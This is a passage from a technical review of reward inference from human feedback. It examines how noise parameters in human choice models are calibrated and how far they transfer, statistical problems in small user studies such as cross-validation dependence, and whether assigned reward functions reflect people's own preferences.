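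For example, suppose a person chooses between A and B, and every candidate reward function scores A higher, by either 0.5 or 2 points. A perfect maximiser always picks A, so a researcher cannot learn the size of the gap from their choices. A noisy chooser with β = 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the researcher can infer the gap from enough choices, but only if they already know β.

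Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough to them. The inference method gave the true reward function a typical probability of 0.25 for the seven-step driver, no better than guessing, and 0.50 for the three-step driver.

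The benefit disappears if the researcher uses the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues assumed a noisy chooser with β = 10, inference for some biased people was worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the starting beliefs. In one grid, a myopic walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. A researcher using the noisy-choice model assumes that the walker considered both, and so infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

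An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or confusing two forms of myopia, often gave better results than assuming noisy choice. However, Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it to the biased behaviour. Overestimating β probably caused some of the damage, and calibration could have reduced it. Their results show that an uncalibrated noisy-choice model can do worse than the starting beliefs, but not that a calibrated one would.

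### When small errors in the human model matter

Even a calibrated model of the human will be somewhat wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much error this can cause in the inferred rewards. In the worst-case result that Schwarzer and colleagues cite, the squared error in the rewards can exceed half its largest possible value, however small the error in the human model.

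In a version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. They want small numbers if an unknown parameter θ is near 0, and large numbers if it is near 1. The model of their behaviour is correct except that, when θ is near 0, they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from a window one trillionth wide around 0.99. They still pick from this window less than once in a thousand times, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the only observation comes from that window, we would infer from the model that θ is near 1 when it is actually near 0.

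Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions that the researcher observes. They also proved a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The constant c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the rewards move away from their best-fitting values. The main condition, *strong log-concavity*, requires c to be greater than zero everywhere.

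Under the true rewards, the model falls short of a perfect fit by the KL divergence. With plenty of data, the inferred rewards fit at least as well as the true ones, so the two differ in fit by at most this divergence. If rewards at a distance d from the inferred ones fit worse by at least (c ÷ 2) × d², then the squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is at most 2 ÷ c times the divergence.

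The divergence in this bound is for the reward function that the researcher is trying to infer. Calibration reduces the divergence for the known reward functions, so it improves the bound for the new one only to the extent that the reduction carries over. The bound is also uninformative when all candidates fit about equally well, because c is then close to zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data identify the true rewards uniquely.

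Log-concavity can fail in ordinary tasks. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues constructed, moving up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A move up is therefore consistent with two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could shift the estimate from one range to the other.

Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence that results from particular biases. For someone with false beliefs about what their actions do, the bound is

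[2 × number of actions × largest reward ÷ (1 − γ)²] × error in the beliefs

In their grid tasks, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor γ of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. The formula guarantees that the divergence shrinks as beliefs become more accurate, but it is far too loose to predict the size of the divergence. In their simulations, more accurate human models led to smaller reward errors.

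Hong and colleagues then tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human. They started with a model of near-optimal play and mixed in more and more of the imitation program. As the mixture came closer to human play, the error in the inferred position fell, and small errors in the model never led to very large errors in the position.

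This is weaker evidence than a held-out reward test. The inference used data generated by the imitation program rather than the players' own games, and the improved models contained part of the program they were meant to predict. In practice, a researcher improving a human model does not have the true model to mix in, and may correct one error while introducing another.

### Noise levels in recent work, 2025 and 2026

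Recent methods allow the noise level to vary more, but researchers still often choose it by hand. Baur and colleagues use separate noise parameters for comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. They set these by hand in their experiments, though they note that one could infer them.

They also used simulated feedback to measure how much overestimating β hurts performance. They assumed a β of 5 for comparisons when the true value was 0.01, and a β of 10 for demonstrations when the true value was 0.1. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to nearly optimal behaviour.

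| Feedback with overestimated β | Task | Score from this feedback alone (accurate β → overestimated β) | Score from all four kinds (accurate β → overestimated β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Cliff grid | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 |
| Comparisons | Sparse-reward grid | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | Cliff grid | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 |
| Demonstrations | Sparse-reward grid | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |

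Other feedback offset most of the damage from unreliable comparisons, but not the damage from unreliable demonstrations. Each grid task had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. With a β of 10, each move in that demonstration presumably counted as strong evidence, enough to outweigh much of the other feedback.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate the noise level and the rewards together from comparisons of language-model answers. Their noise level depends on information about the person making the comparison, such as education or expertise. To separate it from the rewards, they have to fix part of it in advance. For example, they might set β to 1 + g × years of experience and estimate g. Doubling all the rewards would then require halving everyone's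 β, which is impossible for people with no experience because their β is fixed at 1. When the reward functions are known, their scale is already fixed, so no assumption about the size of anyone's β is needed.

A separate noise level for each kind of feedback, or even for each person, does not correct a bias that consistently favours the wrong answer. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), simulated annotators compared answers to questions that tend to elicit bias, and preferred the biased answer to the correct one three times out of four. Language models trained on these preferences with a fixed β gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. The result was about the same for every fixed β tested, from 0.1 to 1.

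Under the noisy-choice formula, annotators prefer the biased answer 75% of the time when β times the reward gap equals the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Choosing a different positive β changes the size of the inferred gap, but the biased answer still gets the higher reward. If the researcher knew the true rewards and calibrated β on these questions, the best fit would be negative, which would reverse the annotators' sound judgements on other questions. If β could not be negative, the best fit would be zero, and the annotators' choices would have no effect on the inferred rewards.

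Accuracy rose to 67.6% when another language model judged how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and training used a lower β for the suspect ones. The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each type of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by no more than one point for the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%. The judge also had to be calibrated on 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias.

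### What a held-out reward function can detect

Testing on a held-out reward function can reveal that β does not transfer, as under optimism. But high regret on the held-out function can have other causes, and the researcher needs further checks to tell them apart:

- If regret falls when the researcher refits β to the held-out function's own feedback, the original β did not transfer. This check uses the known answer, so it can diagnose a problem but cannot count as a test result.
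- If regret falls as the person gives more feedback, there was too little feedback to begin with.
- If belief stays spread over many candidates however much feedback there is, the behaviour does not reveal the rewards under that human model.
- If belief settles on a wrong candidate as feedback accumulates, the human model has the wrong form.

Some failures do not raise regret on the held-out reward function if the test keeps the same grid layout. For example, a model that ignores myopia may infer rewards that are good enough for a grid where the valuable tiles are close together, but fail on one where they are far apart.

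The size of the rewards matters too. Ghosal and colleagues gave all their candidate reward functions the same overall size. In their formula for optimism, doubling every reward has the same effect on the person's beliefs as doubling τ. A β that transfers well between reward functions of one size may therefore fail on larger ones.

An average can also hide a failure on a single reward function. If regret is 0.05 on four reward functions and 0.60 on a fifth, the average is only 0.16, so researchers should report the result for each function separately. Rare failures may not appear in the test. If a fitted β fails badly on one reward function in twenty, a test with five randomly chosen functions will miss the problem 77% of the time.

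## What 35 trials from seven people can show

Each of the seven people in the study contributed five trials, and each person's five fits reused most of the same feedback. The 35 trials are therefore not independent, though 35 independent trials would be a reasonable sample.

### The unit in the published tests

A paired t-test takes a list of n differences, here the regret with β = 1 minus the regret with the fitted β, and calculates

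t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

Ghosal and colleagues do not say whether their statistical tests used the 35 trials or one average for each of the seven people. Their error bars are standard errors over the 35 trials, so the tests probably used trials too.

The p-value of 0.0001 for active selection also suggests that the unit of analysis was the trial. It corresponds to a t of 4.4 if the test used 35 trials, but 9.1 if it used seven personal averages. A t of 9.1 would mean that the average benefit was 3.4 times the standard deviation between people, and seven people are unlikely to agree that closely when each average comes from five noisy trials. The calculations below therefore treat the trial as the unit.

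### Why the trials are related

Fitting β helps most when a participant's reliability is far from the default of β = 1. Someone who is clumsy with the arrow keys may benefit on all five trials, while someone whose reliability is close to the default will benefit little on any. The paired design cancels whatever raises regret equally under both methods, but not these differences in how much participants benefit from fitting.

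The folds also overlap. Each fit uses four reward functions, and any two fits for the same person share three of them, or 15 of the 20 pieces of feedback. Suppose someone makes five comparisons under each reward function, always between paths one point apart, and gets four right under each of the first four functions but only one right under the fifth. In the four folds whose fit includes the fifth function, they get 13 out of 20 right and the fitted β is 0.62. In the remaining fold, they get 16 out of 20 right and β is 1.39. The bad block therefore lowers β in four folds, and the highest β is used to interpret the bad block itself.

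A standard formula converts related trials into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Let m be the number of trials per person and ρ the correlation between two trials from the same person. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, 1 + (m − 1)ρ is 2.2, so the 35 trials provide about as much information as 35 ÷ 2.2, or about 16, independent trials.

Ghosal and colleagues do not report ρ. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb from Nadeau and Bengio (2003) that the correlation between two random splits is roughly the share of the data in the test set, which would be 0.2 here. The rule covers only the reuse of data. Differences between people could raise ρ, so 0.3 is a plausible assumption.

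The next table shows roughly what the published p-values would become after dividing each t by the square root of 1 + 4ρ and accounting for having only seven people from whom to estimate how much people vary.

| Correlation within a person (ρ) | Effective sample | Demonstrations (published p = 0.02) | Active selection (published p = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
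| 0.3 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

### Estimating the error of a cross-validation

Overlap between folds is a general problem in cross-validation. Suppose a researcher has one participant and wants a margin of error for that person's average regret over five folds. Let v be the variance of the regret in one fold and γ the covariance between two folds. Then

true variance of the average = v/5 + (4/5) × γ

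The usual estimate is based on the spread between folds. An error that affects all five folds equally does not add to that spread, so the estimate averages (v − γ)/5, which is too small by exactly γ. The size of γ cannot be determined from the spread between folds.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of cross-validation's variance based on a single cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classification task with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. In simulations by Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, the accuracy estimated from 100 samples was often off by about ten percentage points, and error bars based on the spread between folds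 were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

The seven-person study can avoid this problem because it contains seven separate cross-validations. Each participant's β came only from their own feedback, so the seven personal averages share no data. γ contributes to the spread between those averages whatever its value, so a researcher can get a fair margin of error by treating each person's average as one observation.

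Comparing two methods is also easier than measuring how well a single method performs, as Bates and colleagues note. In this study, only the fitted method has overlapping fits, because β = 1 requires no fitting. So the tests of the difference are probably more trustworthy than each method's own error bars.

More splits of the same data could reduce some of the noise. Eve and colleagues found that, on real datasets, 20 random splits could reduce evaluation noise as much as a test set about 11 times larger. But with only five reward functions, there are few other splits to try. Holding out two functions at a time gives ten splits but leaves only three functions for fitting, and the data would still come from only seven people.

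### A test on seven averages

An exact *sign-flip test* uses the seven personal averages. If fitting β makes no difference, each person's average benefit is as likely to be negative as positive, so the seven signs have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely combinations. The p-value is the share of these combinations that give an overall average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

If all seven people do better with fitting, the observed combination and its mirror image both count, so the two-sided p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016, the lowest possible with seven people. If one person does worse with fitting, by the smallest margin of the seven, the p-value rises to 4/128, or 0.031.

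Ghosal and colleagues ran three tests, one for each feedback condition. Correcting for three tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. With seven participants, a sign-flip test can meet that threshold only if fitting helps every participant on average. With six, the test would miss it even if fitting helped everyone, because the p-value would be 0.031. With eight, the test could meet it even if fitting slightly hurt one participant.

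A t-test on the seven averages can give smaller p-values, but it assumes that the averages follow a roughly normal distribution, which is hard to check with seven numbers.

On this evidence, the result for active selection is the most robust. Under the table's approximation, its p-value is below 0.017 for ρ below about 0.2, and below 0.05 for ρ below about 0.55. This supports a difference between fitted and default β in this condition, but does not show what causes it.

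The result for demonstrations is suggestive. Its published p-value of 0.02 is above the corrected threshold of 0.017, but it would be significant under Holm's method, a less strict correction that would compare it with 0.025. The dependence between trials is a bigger problem, because even a small ρ raises the p-value above 0.05. Still, the simulations with noisy people make a real benefit more likely than this test alone would.

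The comparison result is inconclusive. With ρ = 0.3, the 95% interval extends about 0.6 standard deviations on either side of the small observed difference. It includes both a benefit as large as the one observed for demonstrations and a loss of the same size.

The number of reward functions may be an even tighter limit. If all seven participants had the same five functions, the study sampled only five goals. A sign-flip test that treated reward functions as the unit of analysis could not give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06. The study would then provide some evidence about new people with these goals, but very little about new goals.

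### Claims about seven people and claims about everyone

The dependence matters more for some claims than for others. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of splitting smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, into training and test data. With a random split, a program misidentified the activity about 2% of the time, even with data from only two people. With each person's recordings kept together, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with thirty. The error was lower with the random split because the program could learn how the people in the test data moved.

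By that standard, Ghosal and colleagues did not split their data wrongly. Saeb and colleagues accept tests within one person when the model is personal, and Ghosal and colleagues fitted β separately for each participant, as a product that calibrates itself to each user would. This justifies including the same person in both the training and test data, but five trials from one person still provide evidence about only that person.

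In a published exchange about that study, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little argues that a person's records can resemble one another without being dependent. Once we know whose records they are, knowing one record may not help us predict the next. In one clinical dataset, the average correlation between successive records from the same person was only 0.06. Little also warns that results from holding out one person at a time vary widely when there are few people and they differ a lot.

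Little's argument supports studying a few people in depth. If the claim concerns only these seven participants, their stable differences are part of what the researcher is describing, not a source of sampling error. The 35 trials then count as close to 35 independent observations, apart from the overlap between folds. Whether β carries over from one goal to another is also a question about an individual. Testing one person on enough goals can show that it happens, while an average over many people can hide those for whom it fails. Varoquaux similarly notes that brain imaging studies with many trials per person suffer less from small samples.

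But five trials per person are too few to establish a benefit for any individual, because the lowest possible sign-flip p-value for one participant is again 0.06. If the true benefit is 0.4 standard deviations, about the size observed for demonstrations, a researcher would need about 50 held-out reward functions per person for an 80% chance of detecting it. With five four-second demonstrations for each function, each person would steer for about 17 minutes, plus time to study the grids. A seven-person study on this scale is feasible and could show whether each participant benefits.

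Even if fitting helped all seven people, and they were a random sample, the share of the population that it helps could be as low as 65% (a one-sided 95% bound). Raising that bound requires more participants.

In the same exchange, Varoquaux advises against leave-one-out because a single observation is too small a test set to measure error well, and recommends holding out 10% to 20% of the data. By contrast, *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that under reasonable conditions leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any scheme that divides the data into equal folds. The proof assumes independent observations, so it could apply to one person's randomly drawn reward functions, but not to all 35 trials pooled. With five functions, leave-one-reward-out holds out 20% of the feedback but only one goal, and the remedy is to use more goals.

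### Better analyses of the same data

The first improvement is to publish the average for each of the seven people. Readers could then see whether fitting helped everyone or mostly one or two people, and could run the sign-flip test themselves.

With a *mixed model*, as in the regression by Sumers and colleagues, researchers can use all the individual trials:

benefit on a trial = average benefit + person effect + reward-function effect + remaining noise

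The model can account for dependence between trials that share a person or a reward function. But with seven people, the estimated spread of the person effects is very rough. It can even be zero, and then the model treats each person's trials as unrelated again.

A *cluster bootstrap* draws seven participants at random from the original seven, with repeats allowed, and keeps all five trials for each. The researcher calculates the average benefit in that sample, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the averages as an interval. This accounts for the grouping of trials by participant, but with seven people the interval tends to be about a quarter narrower than one from a t-test on the participants' averages, so it will often be too narrow.

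Researchers can also hold out the person and the reward function together, as Sumers and colleagues did. If everyone had the same five reward functions, the β for each trial would come from the other six people's feedback on the other four functions. Each fit would then use 120 pieces of feedback instead of 20.

The joint split would also show whether a β fitted to other people's feedback works as well as one fitted to the participant's own. If it does, individual calibration would be unnecessary. But different participants' fits would share data, so their averages would no longer be fully independent. The effect is probably small, because a β fitted to 120 pieces of feedback should vary little between folds.

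With a small sample, the analyst's choices can change the result a lot. Varoquaux scrambled the labels in a brain-imaging dataset so that the true accuracy was 50%, then ran almost 50 standard analyses. Their scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 recording sessions, but some reached 71% with only four. In a reward-inference study, such choices include the upper limit on β and whether regret includes the bonus for reaching the goal. Researchers should make them before looking at the results.

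### An eight-person rating study from 2026

Small user studies are still common. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) tested R4, which learns reward functions from ratings of behaviour, with eight participants. Seven rated 159 video clips of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated 115 clips of a one-legged robot hopping. Participants chose their own rating scales and used six to seven grades on average.

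For each person and robot, Kharyal and colleagues trained a reward function on 100 of the ratings and then trained an agent to maximise it. They did this five times. They compared R4 with an earlier rating-based method by scoring the agents on each task's built-in reward function, where higher is better. The hopping agents averaged 1,410 points with R4 and 724 with the earlier method (p = 0.0055). The arm agents averaged −28 with R4 and −45 with the earlier method (p = 0.0047).

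For the hopping robot, six people with five training runs each give 30 scores per method, but the published averages, spreads and t-value fit a test with only six values per method. Kharyal and colleagues seem to have averaged each person's runs and treated each person as one observation, which is the right unit for a claim about people. For the robot arm, seven people gave ratings, but the published figures fit a test with five values per method. There were also five training runs, so that test may have treated each run as one observation.

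Both tests were unpaired, even though the same people's ratings trained both methods. A paired test would compare the methods within each person and so remove differences between people in how informative their ratings were. With six people, an exact sign-flip test could not give a p-value below 0.031, so the much smaller published value relies on the t-test's assumption of normality.

Kharyal and colleagues tested whether R4 works with ratings from different people, not whether a model of those people carries over to new goals. Participants rated only one goal for each robot, and the researchers did not calibrate a human model on other known rewards. Seven of the eight participants also had expertise in computing, a limitation that more clips per person would not fix. Kharyal and colleagues released each participant's ratings, so other researchers can retrain both methods and compare them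 person by person.

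## Whether assigned reward functions stand in for people's own preferences

Testing more people on more reward functions would make the results of Ghosal and colleagues more certain, but the experimenters would still have made up every goal. Users of a real product have their own goals. A human model calibrated on assigned reward functions will help infer those goals only if people make similar errors whether they chose the goal themselves or someone gave it to them.

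### Why experimenters assign rewards

Experimenters assign rewards mainly because they have no better source of right answers. They could ask people to state their preferences as numbers, but those numbers would be another kind of feedback with its own errors, and experimenters would need a human model to interpret them. They could also check whether an inferred reward function predicts a person's later choices. But in simulations by Shah and colleagues, the method that best predicted behaviour inferred rewards that were almost useless for planning.

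Knox and colleagues set out a common pattern for studies with assigned rewards:

1. Teach people a metric for the task, so that they know what counts as good behaviour.
2. Ask them to compare examples of behaviour, and give a learning program their answers but not the metric.
3. Let an agent plan with the learned reward function, and score the agent on the hidden metric.

Their own study measured reward in money. A delivery van moved around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either event ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin was worth $1, and a roadblock cost $1. Participants learned the rules by driving the van around small maps that each taught one or two of them. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths.

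### Partial return and regret

Knox and colleagues used these comparisons to test two human models. Both use the noisy-choice formula but give each path a different score:

partial return = sum of the rewards on the path

negative regret = partial return + best achievable from the last square − best achievable from the first square

Regret here is a score for a path, unlike normalised regret, which is a score for an inferred reward function.

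Suppose the van is ten moves from its destination. Path A goes three squares in the wrong direction and ends on a coin, for a partial return of −2. Path B goes three squares towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. A's partial return is one point higher, but A leaves the van 13 moves from the destination and B leaves it seven away, so A has a regret of 5 and B a regret of 0. With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, while the regret model predicts less than 1%.

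The regret model predicted people's answers better. Its average loss on held-out answers was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for always giving both paths a probability of one half. The regret model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. These are small gains over guessing, although Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

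Knox and colleagues also divided the 1,812 answers into equal sets and learned a reward function from each. With about 180 answers or more in a set, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often. The partial-return model had led to worse driving than random movement on the first 1,437 answers, so they collected the other 375 specifically to improve its results.

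Each model had a fitted scaling factor for the rewards, which plays the same role as β. The factor was calibrated on a known reward function, but every participant had the same one, and only individual answers were held out. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how people judge paths in this delivery task, but it doesn't test whether the fitted scale suits another goal, whether assigned or the person's own.

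The training may also have favoured the regret model. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that this model can recover rewards correctly only if people have correct beliefs about the environment. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may prefer a path towards the left edge. A program that uses the regret model with the grid's true layout will infer that the person values the left edge itself.

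Participants in the delivery study had learned the rules and passed a test on them, so such errors were probably rare. People who pursue their own goals in an unfamiliar system have had no such training. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a path by its partial return plus the person's estimate of what will follow, whether or not that estimate is correct. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how people imagine the future, a reward function learned this way matches the person's goals even if their beliefs are false.

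### Misread rewards and explicit values

Ghosal and colleagues assume in their experiments that one can "incept" a calibration reward function into someone's head, which they acknowledge may be difficult in some settings.

The delivery study gives some idea of how difficult this is. Of 143 participants, 58 did badly on a survey about the rules. Of the other 85, 35 at least once preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that did not. Knox and colleagues removed both groups, which left 50 people. So about two thirds of the participants failed one of the two checks, even after interactive training.

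The noisy-choice formula does not explain the sheep answers well. A path that hits a sheep scores roughly 50 points lower than an ordinary short path. Even with a β of 0.1, the formula gives such a choice a probability below 1%, and with a β of 1 the choice is practically impossible. Inattention or misunderstanding is a more likely explanation, and neither necessarily becomes rarer as the difference in score grows.

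Misreading an assigned reward function has different effects in calibration and in testing. Suppose someone makes five comparisons under each of four calibration functions, always between paths one point apart. They read one function backwards but otherwise make no mistakes. They get 15 out of 20 right, so the fitted β is ln 3, or about 1.1, which understates how reliably they choose the path they believe is better. If they instead misread the held-out function, the method may correctly infer the goal they were pursuing and still score poorly, because the experimenter compares its estimate with the assigned goal.

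Experimenters can reduce misreading by keeping the values in view, as Ghosal and colleagues did throughout their study. But a table of values on the screen reduces a comparison to arithmetic. Someone choosing between two routes home has no such table, and may be unsure how much they mind traffic or forget about the school run until later. If this makes their choices noisier, a β estimated from assigned rewards will be too high, which is the more harmful error. It could also be too low, because people have had years of practice with their own goals and only minutes with an assigned one.

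Errors of movement seem more likely than errors of judgement to carry over from assigned goals to people's own. Someone who presses the arrow keys too late will probably do so whether or not they chose the goal. Ghosal and colleagues found a benefit for demonstrations, where the interface made steering difficult. That finding may therefore be more relevant to people's own preferences than their result for comparisons.

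Removing inattentive participants creates another problem. Knox and colleagues could count a preference for hitting the sheep as a mistake only because they had assigned the reward function. When people express their own preferences, researchers often can't tell a careless answer from an unusual preference, so they can't filter participants the same way. A β fitted to 50 carefully selected people is likely to be too high for the 143 who signed up.

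### Changing what people are shown, taught or asked

The way an experimenter collects preferences can change them, even when the reward function is fixed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to produce such changes in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). They taught people the rewards in the delivery game, then tried to make their answers fit either the partial-return or the regret model. Control groups were given the same game without the intervention.

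In the first experiment, the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, but the instructions did not tell people to use it. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two scores and practised using it. The third changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

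| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention / control) | Change in answers towards that model | Driving with the learned rewards, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Scores shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Scores taught | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Scores taught | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
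| Question reworded | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Question reworded | Regret | 9 / 9 | Small, not significant | Better |

The effects of teaching and rewording are less certain than these p-values suggest. The tests compared individual answers, which are not independent within a group because ten people gave 50 answers each. The test of showing the scores had a larger sample, but a designer could not show scores in practice because doing so requires already knowing the rewards.

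Teaching people to follow the partial-return model made their answers fit the model better but made the learned rewards worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to a weakness in the model. Even a model that describes people's answers accurately can leave the reward function ambiguous. For example, adding $2 to the reward for every move raises the partial return of all three-move paths by $6, so no comparison between them changes. But each ordinary move now earns $1 instead of costing $1, and the best plan may be to drive around forever.

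In a further experiment, ten people per group learned to use one of the scores in the delivery game, then compared paths in a spaceship game with different rewards. Those who had learned partial return continued to use it in the new game (p < 0.01). Those who had learned regret gave answers that fitted the regret model no better than the control group's, which already fitted it fairly well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue also contributed, since people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating. A way of answering can therefore carry over to a new reward function, but here the experimenters had taught it, and the new rewards were also assigned.

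Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the delivery game with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the rewards on a path and where it ended. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards the regret model, which differs from this in that game because it ignores good and bad luck.

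Such effects can also occur when people express their own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed their answers would train a learning system, sometimes overriding their own judgement. With an assigned reward function, however, a researcher can measure how far the interface has moved people's answers from the right ones.

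### Calibrating with one interface and inferring with another

A human model describes a person using a particular interface. If the interface changes between calibration and use, the fitted β and the choice of what goes into the exponent may no longer apply.

Suppose a researcher asks someone which of two paths has better immediate outcomes. When the partial returns differ by one point, the person picks the path with the higher one 90% of the time, so the fitted β for the partial-return model is ln 9, or about 2.2. Later, the same person uses a product where they have to say which path they prefer, and they start to consider where each path leads. Between paths A and B from the earlier example, they choose B, which goes towards the destination.

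The product is not given the value of a coin. If a coin is worth its true value of one point, A has the higher partial return, and the model gives the choice of B a probability of 0.1. If coins are worthless, the paths tie and the probability is 0.5. Each choice of B multiplies the odds that coins are worthless by five, so three choices multiply them by 125. With the default β of 1, three choices would multiply them by only about six. Calibration has made the product more confident in a wrong conclusion because the high β came from a different question.

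Testing on a held-out reward function does not reveal this problem if participants use the same interface throughout. Researchers could calibrate with one interface and test on a held-out reward function with another, or at least calibrate with the product's wording and display. They would still have to remove any table of values or running score that real users won't see.

### Driving lessons with known answers

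Ghosal and colleagues cite a driving study as evidence that calibration with known answers can work. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) asked people to correct a simulated car as it drove towards an orange ball among obstacles. Participants turned a steering wheel to show what the car should do at each moment. Many turned it too far or not far enough, or too early or too late.

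For calibration, everyone corrected the same 16 recorded drives, with the first four as practice. A route planner and a controller calculated the correct wheel angle at each moment. Schrum and colleagues trained a neural network on corrections from 76 people to predict the difference between a person's wheel angle and the correct one. The network summarised each person's style as a short list of numbers. For 42 new people, the researchers froze the network and fitted only these numbers.

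The new participants then taught the car a similar task that was not among the calibration drives. With their corrections adjusted for style, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with a standard method that took the corrections at face value (p < 0.001), and 2.6 times as often as a car that imitated the participants' own driving. The benefit over unadjusted corrections correlated with how early or late people reacted (r = 0.36, p = 0.017), which suggests that the network had learned something real about their errors.

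This is stronger evidence about new people than the seven-person study, and the final test measured what the car did. Schrum and colleagues also report that the network brought the new participants' corrections 37.6% closer to the right answers, but they measured this on the calibration drives used to fit each person's style. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reports a simulation for their pilot study in which the improvement fell only from 61% to 55% on unseen tasks.

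However, the new task had a different layout but the same goal, to reach the ball without crashing. The method also corrects steering without inferring a reward function. Like Shah and colleagues' single planner, it relies on people making the same kinds of error from task to task, but Schrum and colleagues expect that a person's style may change over longer periods.

When people have preferences of their own, calibrating to known answers can also remove those preferences as if they were errors. Suppose the planner turns the wheel 20 degrees to pass an obstacle, while a driver always turns it 30 degrees. Calibration will treat the extra ten degrees as overcorrection and teach the network to remove it, which is right if the driver misjudged the turn but wrong if they were being cautious and wanted more room. In the pilot study, Schrum and colleagues compared people's steering at each moment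 with one best route calculated by a planner, so any other route that a driver preferred would count as an error.

A follow-up, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), predicts a person's errors while they teach, without needing the correct answers at that point. This makes the method easier to use on a new task, but the system still needs some basis for treating a departure from the planner's route as an error.

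### Tests on wants that people bring themselves

No published study appears to have fitted a human model on assigned reward functions and then tested it on people's own preferences. The closest work, *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021), does not use assigned rewards. It studies the order in which people prefer to put things together, such as whether they do the hard steps first or last.

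Nemlekar and colleagues had participants assemble a small object in six steps, in whatever order they liked, which took about four minutes. They used each person's chosen order to estimate how much that person cared about six features, such as keeping the same tool or postponing physical effort. They then used these estimates to predict the order in which the person would build a model aeroplane, a task with 17 steps. They report that the preferences transferred well enough for a robot to anticipate people's actions.

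This supports the idea that some preferences are stable across tasks. But it tests whether the reward function transfers, whereas calibration on assigned rewards depends on whether the human model transfers. Nemlekar and colleagues also had no true weights to compare with their estimates, so they had to score predicted actions. If someone always leaves the long screws until last out of habit, the method can predict this correctly while wrongly inferring that they want to postpone the effort.

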